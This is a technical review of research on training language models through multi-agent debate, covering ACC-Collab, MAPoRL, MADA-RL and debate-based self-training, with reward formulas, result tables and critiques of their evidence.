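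The subtraction itself may have little effect. The generators' accuracy is fixed before the critic writes anything, so the same number is subtracted from the score of every response to a given question, and a correct response still scores two points more than a wrong one. In the basic theory of reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. When the researchers trained critics with the usual GRPO calculation instead, accuracy was 0.8 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

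The next table gives average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500 and two years of AIME. "After debate" is the average accuracy of the three critics in the second and final round, without a vote. For models not trained as generators or critics, identical copies filled all six roles. STILL-3 and DeepScaleR are versions of the same base model that other researchers improved with ordinary reinforcement learning on more data.

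| Average accuracy (%) | Alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.1 | 39.9 |
| *MADA-RL* | 36.7 | 41.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 39.3 | 44.3 |

The trained generators average 36.7% when they answer alone, a measurement missing from *Multiagent Finetuning*. This is 0.6 points above the base model, but both scores have standard errors of 0.3, so the improvement could easily be chance. After debate, the trained team is 2.0 points ahead of untrained copies, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Of those 2.0 points, 0.6 come from better first answers and 1.4 from a larger gain from debate (5.2 points instead of 3.8).

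*MADA-RL* takes the larger benefit as a sign that training made the agents specialise in their roles. The results for other models weaken that interpretation. DeepScaleR and a version of STILL-3 that the researchers retrained with LoRA both gained 5.0 points from the same debate procedure without any training in debate. The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model compared, but the rate was 18.5% for the untrained base model and 19.3% for another model with no debate training.

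The evidence for diversity is also weaker here. When one generator filled all three generator roles and one critic filled all three critic roles, accuracy fell from 41.9% to 41.3%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Subramaniam and colleagues found larger differences between separate and joint tuning, but their joint model also had no division between generators and critics. Dividing the roles may matter more than having several different models in each role.

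The trained team writes about 34,000 tokens per question, and the researchers did not compare it with a vote that used the same number of tokens. One STILL-3 model answering once scores 39.5%, close to the 39.9% that the base model reaches in a six-call debate.

Both research teams suggest distilling the debate into a single model to reduce the computing resources needed, but neither tried it. Samanta and colleagues did train a single model on debate outcomes, using the consensus label to decide which responses it should prefer.

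## Training an actor and a critic to work together

Subramaniam and colleagues trained a critic on debates that ended on the majority's answer, whether or not the critic's own contribution affected the outcome. In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how much a single response changes the chance that a discussion ends on the correct answer, and train the agents only on responses that change it enough. The first version of the paper, from October 2024, was titled *ACC-Debate*.

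### One agent answers and the other comments

The team has two agents. The actor answers the question, and the critic gives feedback on the actor's answer. In *MADA-RL*, by contrast, the critics write new answers of their own. A discussion runs as follows:

1. In round 0, the actor sees only the question and answers it. The critic reads the question and the answer and writes its feedback.
2. In each later round, the actor reads the question, its own previous response and the feedback, and writes an updated answer. The critic then comments again.
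3. After five rounds, numbered 0 to 4, the actor's last answer is the team's final answer. There is no vote.

Estornell and colleagues train both agents to maximise the probability that the actor's last answer is correct. The best way for the critic to comment and the best way for the actor to react depend on each other, so the researchers train one agent at a time. They first train the critic while the actor stays fixed, then train the actor to work with the new critic. One pass through both agents produces ACC-Collab, and a second pass produces ACC-Collab+.

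This objective scores only the last answer, so an actor isn't penalized for a wrong first answer if the critic's feedback leads it to the right one. Better first answers will usually help, but the training doesn't reward them directly.

### Scoring a response by where it leads

Whether the last answer is right says little about a comment the critic made three rounds earlier. Estornell and colleagues therefore give each response a score of its own, the partial-trajectory reward:

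r(z) = probability that the actor's final answer is correct, given the question and the discussion up to response z

Estimating r directly would mean simulating the rest of the discussion many times. To save computation, the researchers simulate only the next round several times and use the share of correct answers as the estimate. If seven of ten simulated answers are correct, r is about 0.7. This shortcut could undervalue a comment that needs two rounds to take effect, but they found that it produced good training data.

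The critic's score depends on what the actor does next. A true remark that the actor ignores earns the critic nothing extra.

### Guided trajectories

Preference training requires a better and a worse response at the same point in a discussion. One way to get such a pair is to sample many responses, score them all, and keep the best and the worst. Scoring them all takes a lot of computation, and on hard questions the model may never write a good response.

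Estornell and colleagues instead obtain three responses at each point. One is the agent's natural response. For the second, the prompt includes the correct answer and tells the agent to support it. For the third, the prompt does the same with a wrong answer. In their conference slides, Estornell and colleagues call the last two "hinted" and "anti-hinted". After estimating r for all three, they compare the scores with a threshold, ε:

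- If r(hinted) − r(natural) is at least ε, they keep a pair in which the hinted response is preferred and the natural one rejected.
- Otherwise, if r(natural) − r(anti-hinted) is at least ε, they keep a pair in which the natural response is preferred and the anti-hinted one rejected.
- If neither difference reaches ε, they discard the example.

The treasure chest question, whose correct answer is 595, can serve as an illustration. The estimates below are invented, and the threshold is 0.2.

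| Actor's natural response | r, natural | r, hinted (595) | r, anti-hinted (225) | Pair kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Hinted over natural |
| 595, with shaky working | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Natural over anti-hinted |
| 595, with clear working | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | None |

In the first case, a different response would probably have led the discussion to the right answer, so the actor should learn to write it. In the second, the actor was heading for the right answer, but a bad response could easily have led it to a wrong one. In the third, the actor would almost always reach the right answer even after a wrong one, so there is little to learn. The threshold therefore concentrates training on the responses most likely to change a discussion's outcome.

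During training, the prompt no longer includes the hint, so the agent has to learn to write the same response without it. *ACC-Debate* credits this idea to *STaR* (2022), a method in which a model justifies answers it is told are correct and then trains on the justifications. *STaR* also warns that many of these justifications are poor when a guess has a high chance of being right, as with yes-or-no questions. The same could happen here, because a response that persuades the actor of the right answer passes the threshold even if its reasoning is bad.

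Estornell and colleagues checked whether training on hints had made the models' reasoning worse. They had GPT-4o grade the reasoning in 500 discussions that had ended in correct answers, for trained and untrained teams. On yes-or-no questions, Llama-3's reasoning was right 79.4% of the time before training and 89.4% after one pass. The trained teams scored higher in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The results show no sign of a general decline in reasoning, though the grader was itself a language model and graded only discussions that ended correctly.

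The method needs ground-truth labels to write the hints and to score the simulated answers. Unlike the method of Subramaniam and colleagues, it cannot run on questions without labels. But with the labels, the agents can learn from questions that both of them would have got wrong.

### From pairs to new weights

Each agent trains on its own pairs with DPO. For a prompt x, a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* is:

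loss = −log σ( β log [π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] )

Here π is a response's current probability, π₀ is its probability when training started, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The constant β controls how far the model may move away from its starting point. In ACC-Collab, x includes the responses from the previous round. (The formula printed in the paper lacks β, the minus sign and the logarithms of the ratios, presumably by mistake.)

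At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response e² (about 7.4) times as likely and the rejected one e³ (about 20) times less likely. The expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so training can lower the loss while making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. Estornell and colleagues therefore add another term to the loss that directly rewards making the preferred response more likely. They took it from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), in which Pang, Yuan and colleagues found it crucial for training on reasoning problems.

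### Results after five rounds

The researchers used three open models: Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama-3 (8 billion). The five benchmarks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MMLU, BBH (a mixture of hard tasks), SCIQ (multiple-choice science questions) and ARC (multiple-choice reasoning questions). Each team was trained on some of a benchmark's questions and tested on others from the same benchmark, so it is unknown whether its skill carries over to other kinds of questions.

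The next table compares the trained pair, after one pass of training, with a debate among four untrained agents in the style of Du and colleagues. Every score is accuracy after five rounds.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama-3, untrained | Llama-3, trained | Mistral, untrained | Mistral, trained | Gemma-2, untrained | Gemma-2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 81.1 | 88.7 | 79.8 | 87.7 | 75.9 | 84.0 |
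| MMLU | 63.5 | 64.4 | 56.2 | 61.0 | 57.8 | 51.0 |
| BBH | 51.4 | 59.3 | 46.2 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 51.3 |
| SCIQ | 92.3 | 95.2 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 91.8 |
| ARC | 87.4 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Average | 75.1 | 79.1 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 70.6 | 72.7 |

The trained pair did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Its lead is about eight points on BoolQ with every model, six to eight on BBH, and two or less on ARC. The paper's 95% confidence intervals are mostly narrower than one point either way, but they appear to leave out the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions. BBH had 1,260 questions, which alone gives a score near 50% a margin of error of almost three points. The gains on BoolQ and BBH are too large for this uncertainty to explain, but the smaller gains are less certain.

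DebateGPT, a single model trained on the outcomes of debates, is a harder baseline to beat. Estornell and colleagues also scored it after five rounds of discussion. The trained pair beat it by an average of 2.6 points across the benchmarks with Llama-3 and 3.1 with Mistral, but DebateGPT was ahead by 0.3 points with Gemma-2.

Gemma-2 lost that comparison because of MMLU, where training lowered its accuracy from 57.8% to 51.0%. The drop seems to come from training the actor. A trained actor with an untrained critic scored 51.9%, while an untrained actor with a trained critic scored 56.6%. Estornell and colleagues don't explain the failure. It may be that MMLU depends heavily on recalled facts, and a hint can lead a small model to argue for a fact it couldn't recall. Training on such responses might make the model sound confident without adding to the facts it can recall. But Mistral, which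 had similar accuracy on MMLU before training, improved on it by 4.8 points.

A second pass of training had mixed effects. It raised Mistral's average from 75.0% to 78.5%, mostly through gains on MMLU and BBH, but raised Llama-3's by only 0.2 points. Gemma-2's average stayed at 72.7% because a partial recovery on MMLU, to 55.5%, offset losses on other benchmarks. Estornell and colleagues recommend using held-out questions to check whether further training does harm.

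The paper does not compare the actor-critic pair with a vote over independent answers, the first comparison sceptics of debate would ask for. The pair needs five responses from the actor and four from the critic to reach a final answer. A vote over nine independent answers from the trained actor would use the same number of model calls and might be as accurate.

### What the critic learns

Training visibly changes the critic's behaviour. One of the paper's examples uses a question about Aronson and Mills's psychology experiment on initiation into groups. The actor wrongly answers that people who went through a severe initiation rated the group as less interesting. The untrained critic calls this correct and adds a supporting remark. The trained critic argues for the right answer, that they found the group more interesting, and suggests that shared discomfort can strengthen people's attachment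 to a group.

According to Estornell and colleagues, this pattern is common. Untrained critics are too agreeable to get the actor to change its answer, while trained ones disagree more often and in more detail. Some of the untrained critic's agreeableness may come from its prompt, which instructs it to improve the response by adding details the actor might have missed. This encourages elaboration more than objections. Prompting the critic to look for mistakes might have narrowed the gap between untrained and trained critics without any training, but the researchers do not report trying this.

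The trained critic's feedback is sometimes incoherent. For a question about archaeological sites, the feedback describes the actor's justification for a wrong answer as correct, then argues for a different option, which is the right one. The hints may have caused this, since the guided prompt specified which answer the critic should support and left it to find reasons. In another example, the feedback supports a wrong answer and rules out two of the alternatives.

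All the examples in the paper begin with a wrong answer from the actor, so they can't show how often the trained critic objects to correct answers. That matters because Wynn and colleagues found that agents readily abandon correct answers. The training discourages such objections to some extent, because an anti-hinted comment that would have moved a correct actor to a wrong answer becomes the rejected half of a pair. The higher final scores also suggest that helpful objections outnumber harmful ones, except perhaps for Gemma-2 on MMLU.

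Estornell and colleagues noticed no comparable change in the style of the actor's responses. They simply became more accurate.

### The actor before any feedback

In round 0, the actor has seen only the question, so its answer tests standalone accuracy. On BoolQ, the trained actor was more accurate in this round than models trained with SFT or by the DebateGPT method. Estornell and colleagues conclude that their training can "in some cases" produce a better model even without discussion.

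The ACC-Collab paper plots accuracy round by round for all five benchmarks but does not state the values, so the size of this standalone gain is hard to determine. It summarizes the results as the percentage improvement from the first round to the last, averaged over the benchmarks, and ACC-Collab+ has the largest improvement with all three models. That is evidence that the trained agents gain more from discussion, but it doesn't show how good their first answers were. The abstract of *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, which also trains an actor and a critic by preference learning, gives separate figures for the two. On MATH-500, its Ministral-based system scored 58.2% on the first turn and 63.2% by a majority vote over five refinement steps. A user who asked only once would not get the five-point gain from refining and voting.

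In a second experiment, *ACC-Collab* pairs a trained actor with an untrained critic, but the result doesn't show how accurate the actor is on its own. With Llama-3, this team scored 86.7% on BoolQ, only two points below the fully trained pair. That score was measured after five rounds, when the actor had read four comments and had four chances to revise. It therefore combines any improvement in the actor's first answers with any improvement in how it uses feedback. If the untrained critic mostly agreed with the actor, the first answers may have been nearly as accurate, but only the round-0 score could confirm that.

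The reverse pairing, a trained critic with an untrained actor, is easier to interpret because the actor's standalone accuracy cannot have changed. With Mistral on BBH, this team scored 51.8%, almost the same as the fully trained pair's 51.9% and well above the 46.2% of untrained debate. A team can therefore achieve almost all of its gain over untrained debate without any training of the model that answers the questions. However, the test did not include an untrained actor with an untrained critic, so some of the gain may come from replacing four debaters with an actor and a critic.

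Elsewhere, training the actor mattered more. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, replacing an untrained critic with a trained one added 0.5 points when the actor was trained, while replacing an untrained actor with a trained one added 1.4 points when the critic was trained. The 1.4-point gain could come from better first answers, better revision or both.

It is also unclear whether the actor was trained directly on its first answers (round 0). The published algorithm collects preference pairs only from round 1 onwards, when the actor has already read feedback. But the loss formula includes round 0, and the appendix contains a guided prompt for answering without any discussion. If the actor was trained only on later rounds, the improvement in its first answers on BoolQ shows that learning from discussion can carry over to answering alone. If it was also trained on round 0, the improvement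 may come from ordinary preference training on single answers.

Such training can beat SFT by a wide margin without any discussion. Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and trained the model on the pairs with the same combination of DPO and the added term. After one pass, the model's standalone accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%. SFT on the reference solutions reached only 63.5%, and SFT on the model's own preferred solutions reached 65.2%. The trained actor's lead over SFT on BoolQ could also come from preference training alone. Testing this would require training a model on preference pairs from the same questions without a critic.

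## Reinforcement learning on group discussion

In *MAPoRL* (ACL 2025), Park, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several agents at the same time. Groups of the trained models gained more than ten points on grade-school maths through discussion. The researchers also tested the models with the question alone, which shows whether a model has become better at solving problems or only at discussing them, and found no improvement. An earlier preprint, *MAPoRL2* (2025), gives the details.

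### When collaboration pays

Park and colleagues motivate the method with a simplified game. Two agents work on a question over several turns, and in each turn an agent either collaborates, by offering an exploratory idea or a partial solution, or acts alone, by taking a conventional approach. Collaborating is less likely than acting alone to give a right answer immediately, but it may help the group with a hard problem. Once the agents have collaborated often enough, they achieve "synergy", and each receives the reward for an almost certainly correct solution.

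Call the three rewards R_col, R_ind and R_syn, and suppose the partner collaborates with probability π. In a game of two turns where synergy requires both agents to collaborate in the first, an agent can expect:

acting alone: R_ind + R_ind

collaborating: R_col + πR_syn + (1 − π)R_ind

Collaborating is the better choice if

π(R_syn − R_ind) ≥ R_ind − R_col

which is the condition in the paper. (The paper sets the threshold for synergy at one collaborative action, but the condition fits a game in which both agents must collaborate.)

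With rewards of 1 for synergy, 0.6 for acting alone and 0.4 for collaborating, the condition becomes 0.4π ≥ 0.2, so an agent should collaborate only if its partner does so at least half the time. Acting alone earns 1.2 over the two turns. Collaborating earns 1.32 with a partner that collaborates 80% of the time and 1.12 with one that does so 30% of the time.

Park and colleagues therefore argue against training one agent at a time. If the partner is an ordinary model that seldom contributes anything useful, the agent does best by ignoring it, and successful training will teach it to do so. When both agents learn, each agent's partner can change too. In the example, each receives 1.4 if both collaborate. They derive a condition under which two such learners will collaborate. With these rewards, the synergy reward must exceed 0.8, the point above which both agents get a higher reward by collaborating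 than by both acting alone. In simulated games of 10 and 20 turns, an agent that optimised its play against a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating even when the partner collaborated 70% of the time, while two agents that optimised jointly collaborated much more.

The game shows that joint training makes collaboration possible but doesn't guarantee it, which is a weaker conclusion than "agents must train together". In the example, acting alone is also a stable outcome for the pair, because an agent that switches to collaborating by itself earns 1.0 instead of 1.2. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard method of joint training consistently taught agents to free-ride, leaving the work to a partner, and that these agents then did poorly with partners they had not trained with.

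The experiments with language models do not settle the question either. The preprint's five experiments compare jointly trained agents with untrained ones or with models that learned by imitation. None trains one agent by reinforcement learning beside a fixed partner, which is the comparison the game is about. Park and colleagues still conclude in the abstract of the final ACL version that training single models is insufficient, but the baseline they name for joint training is the same group of models before training.

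### Rewarding an answer for what follows it

The discussions use the format of Du and colleagues, and training proceeds as follows:

1. The agents debate the question over several turns, reading all the responses so far before each revision.
2. A separate model, the verifier, scores every response from 0 to 1.
3. Each response earns a reward that combines its own score with the scores of the responses that come after it.
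4. PPO updates the agents, each of which has separate weights for each turn.

The verifier estimates the probability that a solution will end in the correct answer. Park and colleagues trained it on 7,463 GSM8K problems with known answers, then trained the agents on 12,800 other problems from TinyGSM, a synthetic extension of GSM8K. They kept the two sets separate to stop the agents from overfitting to the verifier, and did the same with ANLI, a test of logical inference whose examples are designed to be hard for language models. Unlike a check of the final answer, a learned verifier can give partial credit to a promising solution. But it can also be wrong, and agents may learn to write solutions that it scores too highly.

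The reward for a response is a weighted average:

reward = (own score + γ × group's average score one turn later + γ² × group's average score two turns later + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later responses count. Suppose an agent's second-turn response scores 0.6, the two agents' third-turn responses score 0.9 and 0.7, and γ is 0.5. The third-turn average is 0.8, so the reward is (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5, or about 0.67. This is higher than the response's own score because the group did better in the next turn. A last-turn response has no later responses to count, so its reward is its own score. ACC-Collab estimates a response's effect by simulating an extra round, whereas this method estimates it from the training discussions.

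PPO then works much as it does for a single model, except that its critic network predicts the reward from the whole conversation so far. A penalty keeps the agents from drifting too far from the original model. The training is multi-agent because each agent's reward depends on the replies of a partner that is also learning.

Park and colleagues also tried adding bonuses for two kinds of helpful behaviour. The bonuses α₀ and α₁ concern how an agent revises its own answer, while β₀ and β₁ concern how the majority changes after reading that agent's answer.

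| Change from one turn to the next | Bonus | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's answer goes from wrong to right | +α₀ | Majority was wrong |
| Agent's answer goes from wrong to right | +α₁ | Majority was right |
| Majority goes from wrong to right | +β₀ | Agent's earlier answer was wrong |
| Majority goes from wrong to right | +β₁ | Agent's earlier answer was right |

Changes from right to wrong reduce the agent's reward by the same amounts. The β₀ bonus is odd for anyone interested in standalone accuracy, since it rewards an agent for a wrong answer that happens to steer the others toward the right one.

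The bonuses had little effect, so most of the method's success must come from the basic reward. Park and colleagues measured how far helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones in two-turn discussions. When the majority was right, raising α₁ increased that margin from 17.6% to 19.2% of responses. None of the other three bonuses moved its target by more than about 0.3 percentage points. The paper reports a 17.2% improvement for β₀, but that is relative to a very small starting figure. Two column headings in the tables also appear to be swapped, so the percentage seems to describe cases where the agent's earlier answer was right, which β₀ does not reward.

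### Fewer right answers lost

For the main experiment, Park and colleagues trained two agents based on Phi-3-mini, a small open model, and then tested groups of three, using three turns in both cases. They trained only the second and third turns and left the first-turn model unchanged, partly because they thought the first turn depended on knowledge rather than collaboration, and partly to keep the comparison with untrained agents fair. The table shows how answers on GSM8K changed from one turn to the next.

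| Share of answers on GSM8K (%) | Untrained, turn 2 | Trained, turn 2 | Untrained, turn 3 | Trained, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed right | 58.6 | 65.4 | 59.0 | 77.3 |
| Wrong to right | 10.2 | 14.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Right to wrong | 9.1 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 2.4 |
| Stayed wrong | 22.1 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 16.6 |

Both groups start at 67.7% because they use the same first-turn model. At turn 2, the untrained agents correct 10.2% of answers but change 9.1% from right to wrong, a net gain of only 1.1 points. The trained agents correct 14.3% and change only 2.3% from right to wrong, which raises their accuracy to 79.7%. Of their 10.9-point lead, 4.1 points come from correcting more wrong answers and 6.8 from keeping more right ones. In the third turn, the untrained group loses about five points and the trained group gains one.

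Wynn and colleagues found that untrained agents often abandon right answers, and Choi and colleagues showed that accuracy would rise a good deal if agents kept them. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning achieved much of that without telling the agents which answers were right, which bears on the sceptics' case.

On ANLI, training raised corrections at turn 2 from 7.6% to 12.7%, but it also raised the share of correct answers changed to wrong ones, from 7.2% to 8.6%. The trained group was still more accurate after three turns, at about 53% compared with 47% for untrained agents. Training seems to have made the agents more likely to change their answers in general, but more selective about those changes only on GSM8K.

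The prompts in the paper's appendix suggest one simple reason for the success. At turn 2, agents see the verifier's score next to every answer, so an agent could do well by learning to adopt the highest-scoring answer, whatever the reasoning behind it. A group could do something similar without training the agents, by having the verifier pick the best first-turn answer, as Cobbe and colleagues did when they introduced GSM8K. The preprint doesn't report that baseline, so readers can't tell how much of the 13-point gain over three turns comes from agents weighing each other's arguments and how much from following the verifier's scores.

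It is also not entirely clear which accuracy these figures measure. Park and colleagues decide the group's final answer by majority vote and split the credit for ties. They describe the shares in the table as shares of responses, but the shares add up to the accuracies they report for the group. The simplest reading is that both sets of figures describe the group's majority answer. If so, 67.7% is the accuracy of the first-round vote, and the exchange gain after three turns is about 13 points with training and minus 4 without it.

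### New tasks, and learning by imitation

Park and colleagues trained the agents on one dataset and tested them on the other to find out whether they had learned something general about discussion. The next table compares the results with those of agents trained and tested on the same dataset, whose accuracy can be calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Group accuracy (%) | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
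|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K, trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K, trained on GSM8K | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| ANLI, untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI, trained on GSM8K | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |
| ANLI, trained on ANLI | 48.1 | 52.2 | 53.2 |

Some of the skill carries over to a different task. Agents trained on logical inference (ANLI) gain 4.3 points by discussing maths problems, about a third of what agents trained on maths gain. Agents trained on maths gain 2.5 points by discussing logical inference problems, about half of what agents trained on ANLI gain. The ANLI agents can't have learned much arithmetic from their training, so their gain on maths supports the view that they learned how to discuss.

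At turn 3, the trained agents lead the untrained agents by eight points on GSM8K and four on ANLI. Part of this lead arises because the untrained group gets worse as it keeps talking, so it overstates the transfer. Compared with the untrained group's best turn, the leads are 3.2 and 2.1 points. With 1,319 test questions for GSM8K and 1,200 for ANLI, each score has a standard error of a little over one point, so the evidence for transfer is moderate. Agents that had learned to trust a verifier's score could also carry that habit to a new task if its prompts also included scores.

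The researchers also tested whether imitating good discussions would have been enough. They generated 12,800 discussions of GSM8K-style problems with untrained models and discarded those that were badly formatted or ended on a wrong majority answer. From the rest, they took the 1,280 whose final answers the verifier scored highest and trained a model on them with SFT. Its accuracy was 57.8% at turn 2 and 52.5% at turn 3, about 11 points below the untrained model at both turns. Surprised by this result, they repeated the evaluation at several sampling temperatures, and the decline persisted.

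This is weak evidence against SFT as such. The imitation run used a tenth as many examples as the reinforcement learning, and choosing discussions by the verifier's confidence probably favoured easy questions on which the agents agreed from the start, which teach a model very little about when to change an answer. Subramaniam and colleagues did improve their groups with a supervised method that mixes corrected answers with unchanged ones. The drop of 11 points also suggests that this fine-tuning damaged something more basic than collaboration, but Park and colleagues don't report the standalone score for the imitation model needed to confirm this.

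### The same models without discussion

The main result may simply reflect the agents getting better at maths, because during training they wrote full solutions to thousands of problems and earned rewards for correct ones. To check, Park and colleagues gave the trained models only the original question, with no earlier answers to read.

| Accuracy given only the question (%) | Original model | Trained for turn 2 | Trained for turn 3 |
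|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.9 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| ANLI | 45.1 | 45.8 | 45.3 |

None of the four changes is larger than 0.7 points, and one is negative. If the test used the full test sets, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so all four differences are well within chance. The test could miss a real change of two or three points, but not one of the size seen in the group. The same weights that take part in a 12-point improvement at turn 2 on GSM8K give no measurable benefit to a user who asks one model one question.

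The original model's 60.9% is also lower than the group's 67.7% at turn 1. Voting would explain the difference, and so might a higher length limit, since Park and colleagues let untrained agents write up to 600 tokens in discussions but normally capped responses at 300. Training can't explain it, because the first-turn model had not been trained.

Every training example showed the model other agents' answers, and no reward depended on how well it answered a question without them. The test therefore shows that a group can get much better at discussion while its members get no better at solving problems alone. It doesn't rule out improvement in standalone answers when training includes them. The reward formula also applies to first-turn answers. An agent trained on that turn would receive its own answer's verifier score plus a share of the group's later scores, which is close to ordinary reinforcement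 learning on single answers with an added reward for influencing the group's later answers.

Park and colleagues may have trained such agents. In their two-turn experiments, the bonuses for influencing the majority can only apply to first-turn answers, so those runs presumably updated the first turn as well. They report how answers changed during these discussions but not how accurate the models were when answering alone.

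The test shows that practice in revising does not automatically make a model better at answering alone. A small model with this amount of training showed no detectable improvement, although learning to find and correct mistakes in wrong solutions might have been expected to help it avoid the same mistakes when starting from scratch. If the agents were mostly choosing among visible answers, perhaps with the help of visible scores, there was little reason to expect an improvement, because a model answering alone has nothing to choose from.

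Later multi-agent reinforcement learning has produced some small standalone gains. In *CoMAS*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B to propose, criticise and score solutions, with the solver's and critic's rewards always adding up to one. When they tested the trained models alone on seven benchmarks of maths, coding, science and general knowledge, repeating the evaluation with five random seeds, average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.2%. They also re-implemented MAPoRL with a rule-based checker instead of the learned verifier, and that version averaged 55.4%. It gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but did not improve on MMLU. Xue and colleagues don't say whether their version trained the first turn, so its results may not contradict the original test. TTRL, which rewards agreement with the majority and involves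 no discussion, averaged 55.5% in the same comparison, so the gain from MAPoRL can't be attributed to debate. The generators in *MADA-RL*, which do train on bare questions, gained only 0.6 points alone, though *Learning from Self-Debate* reports a single-model gain from training on first and revised answers together.

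## Training one model on the outcomes of debates

Du and colleagues hoped that a model could learn to give a debate's final answer directly, so that one copy could replace several. Subramaniam and others took an early step toward this in 2024 with DebateGPT. Estornell and colleagues used DebateGPT as a baseline but mostly scored it after discussion, so their figures are weak evidence of how much its standalone accuracy improved. Two methods from 2025 have published standalone results, and their gains are much larger than the roughly two points in *Multiagent Finetuning*.

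### Rewarding a model for the debated answer

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, trained six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using debates as the only source of answers. They started by changing the debate prompt, because small models did badly with the one from Du and colleagues. Agents often dropped a right answer for a wrong one that a peer stated confidently, and they tended to prefer longer explanations whatever the logic. The new prompt, called Reflect-Critique-Refine, has three parts:

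1. Each agent looks for errors in its own reasoning.
2. It criticises the solutions of two other agents.
3. It gives an updated answer, which may differ from its last one only if it adds a new step of reasoning.

The debate ends when all agents agree or the rounds run out. If they run out, the majority answer wins. This prompt raised the accuracy of three-agent debates over the older prompt by an average of 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on GSM-Plus (a harder set of variations on GSM8K questions) and 0.7 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. The prompts printed in the preprint's appendix are looser than this description. They include instructions to find errors and then defend, correct or adopt an answer, but they don't require exactly two critiques or a new step.

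For training, the model sees only the question and writes eight responses. GRPO uses this reward:

reward = 2 × match + 0.5 × format + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

Match is 1 if the answer equals the consensus label and 0 otherwise, format is 1 if the response follows the required template, and length is in tokens. A well-formatted response of 120 tokens earns about 2.68 if it matches the label and 0.68 if it doesn't.

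Srivastava and colleagues extract a combined explanation from each debate and store it beside the label, but the published reward formula uses only the label. As written, the method is close to TTRL, which rewards agreement with a plain majority vote, except that it uses the debated label and adds bonuses for format and brevity. The paper lacks a comparison with TTRL, which would show what the debate contributes. When all agents agreed at the start, the debated label and the voted label are the same. Training on those questions seems to have helped. On GSM-Plus, training on all questions beat training only on the ones that needed discussion by 4.4 points on average, though it also used more data.

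### Standalone results by model size

Each cell below gives a single model's accuracy before and after one round of debate and training.

| Accuracy alone (%) | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MATH | ARC-Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.8 → 73.1 | 42.0 → 55.9 | 45.1 → 52.2 | 69.2 → 68.4 | 19.4 → 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.1 → 86.1 | 61.8 → 69.5 | 61.4 → 67.1 | 83.5 → 84.0 | 28.1 → 30.5 |
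| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7 → 88.3 | 68.6 → 74.7 | 73.1 → 77.2 | 87.2 → 90.9 | 32.8 → 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.8 → 93.7 | 71.8 → 78.9 | 76.2 → 80.1 | 90.3 → 93.1 | 41.3 → 43.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6 → 75.1 | 45.7 → 53.8 | 39.8 → 43.8 | 73.1 → 77.2 | 26.1 → 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.7 → 86.8 | 55.6 → 66.2 | 46.7 → 49.4 | 77.7 → 86.5 | 27.5 → 34.1 |

Accuracy rose in 28 of the 30 cases, by an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, 4.6 on MATH and about three on each of the other benchmarks. The smallest model gained most on mathematics but nothing on ARC-Challenge, where Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nine points.

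These scores are probably somewhat too high. The preprint's appendix lists six training runs for every model on GSM8K, GSM-Plus and ARC-Challenge, one for each combination of three training lengths and two sampling temperatures. For 15 of the 18 pairs of model and benchmark, the score in the main table is the best of the six, and Srivastava and colleagues don't say that they used separate questions to choose it. On GSM8K, only 17 of the 36 runs beat the untrained model, and a few collapsed, including one that left Llama-3.1-8B at 0.15%. On GSM-Plus, 32 of the 36 runs beat the untrained model, so that gain doesn't depend on picking the best run.

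GSM-Plus has a different weakness, because the models probably trained on questions closely related to the test questions, though without the correct answers. GSM-Plus consists of variations on the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, and its training pool has 10,552 questions, exactly eight for each of them.

The appendix also gives the accuracy of a vote over three answers from each untrained model. On GSM8K, the vote was more accurate than a single answer from the trained model in five of six cases, so a user could have done as well by asking the original model three times. On GSM-Plus, which is harder, the trained model's single answer was more accurate than the vote in all six cases.

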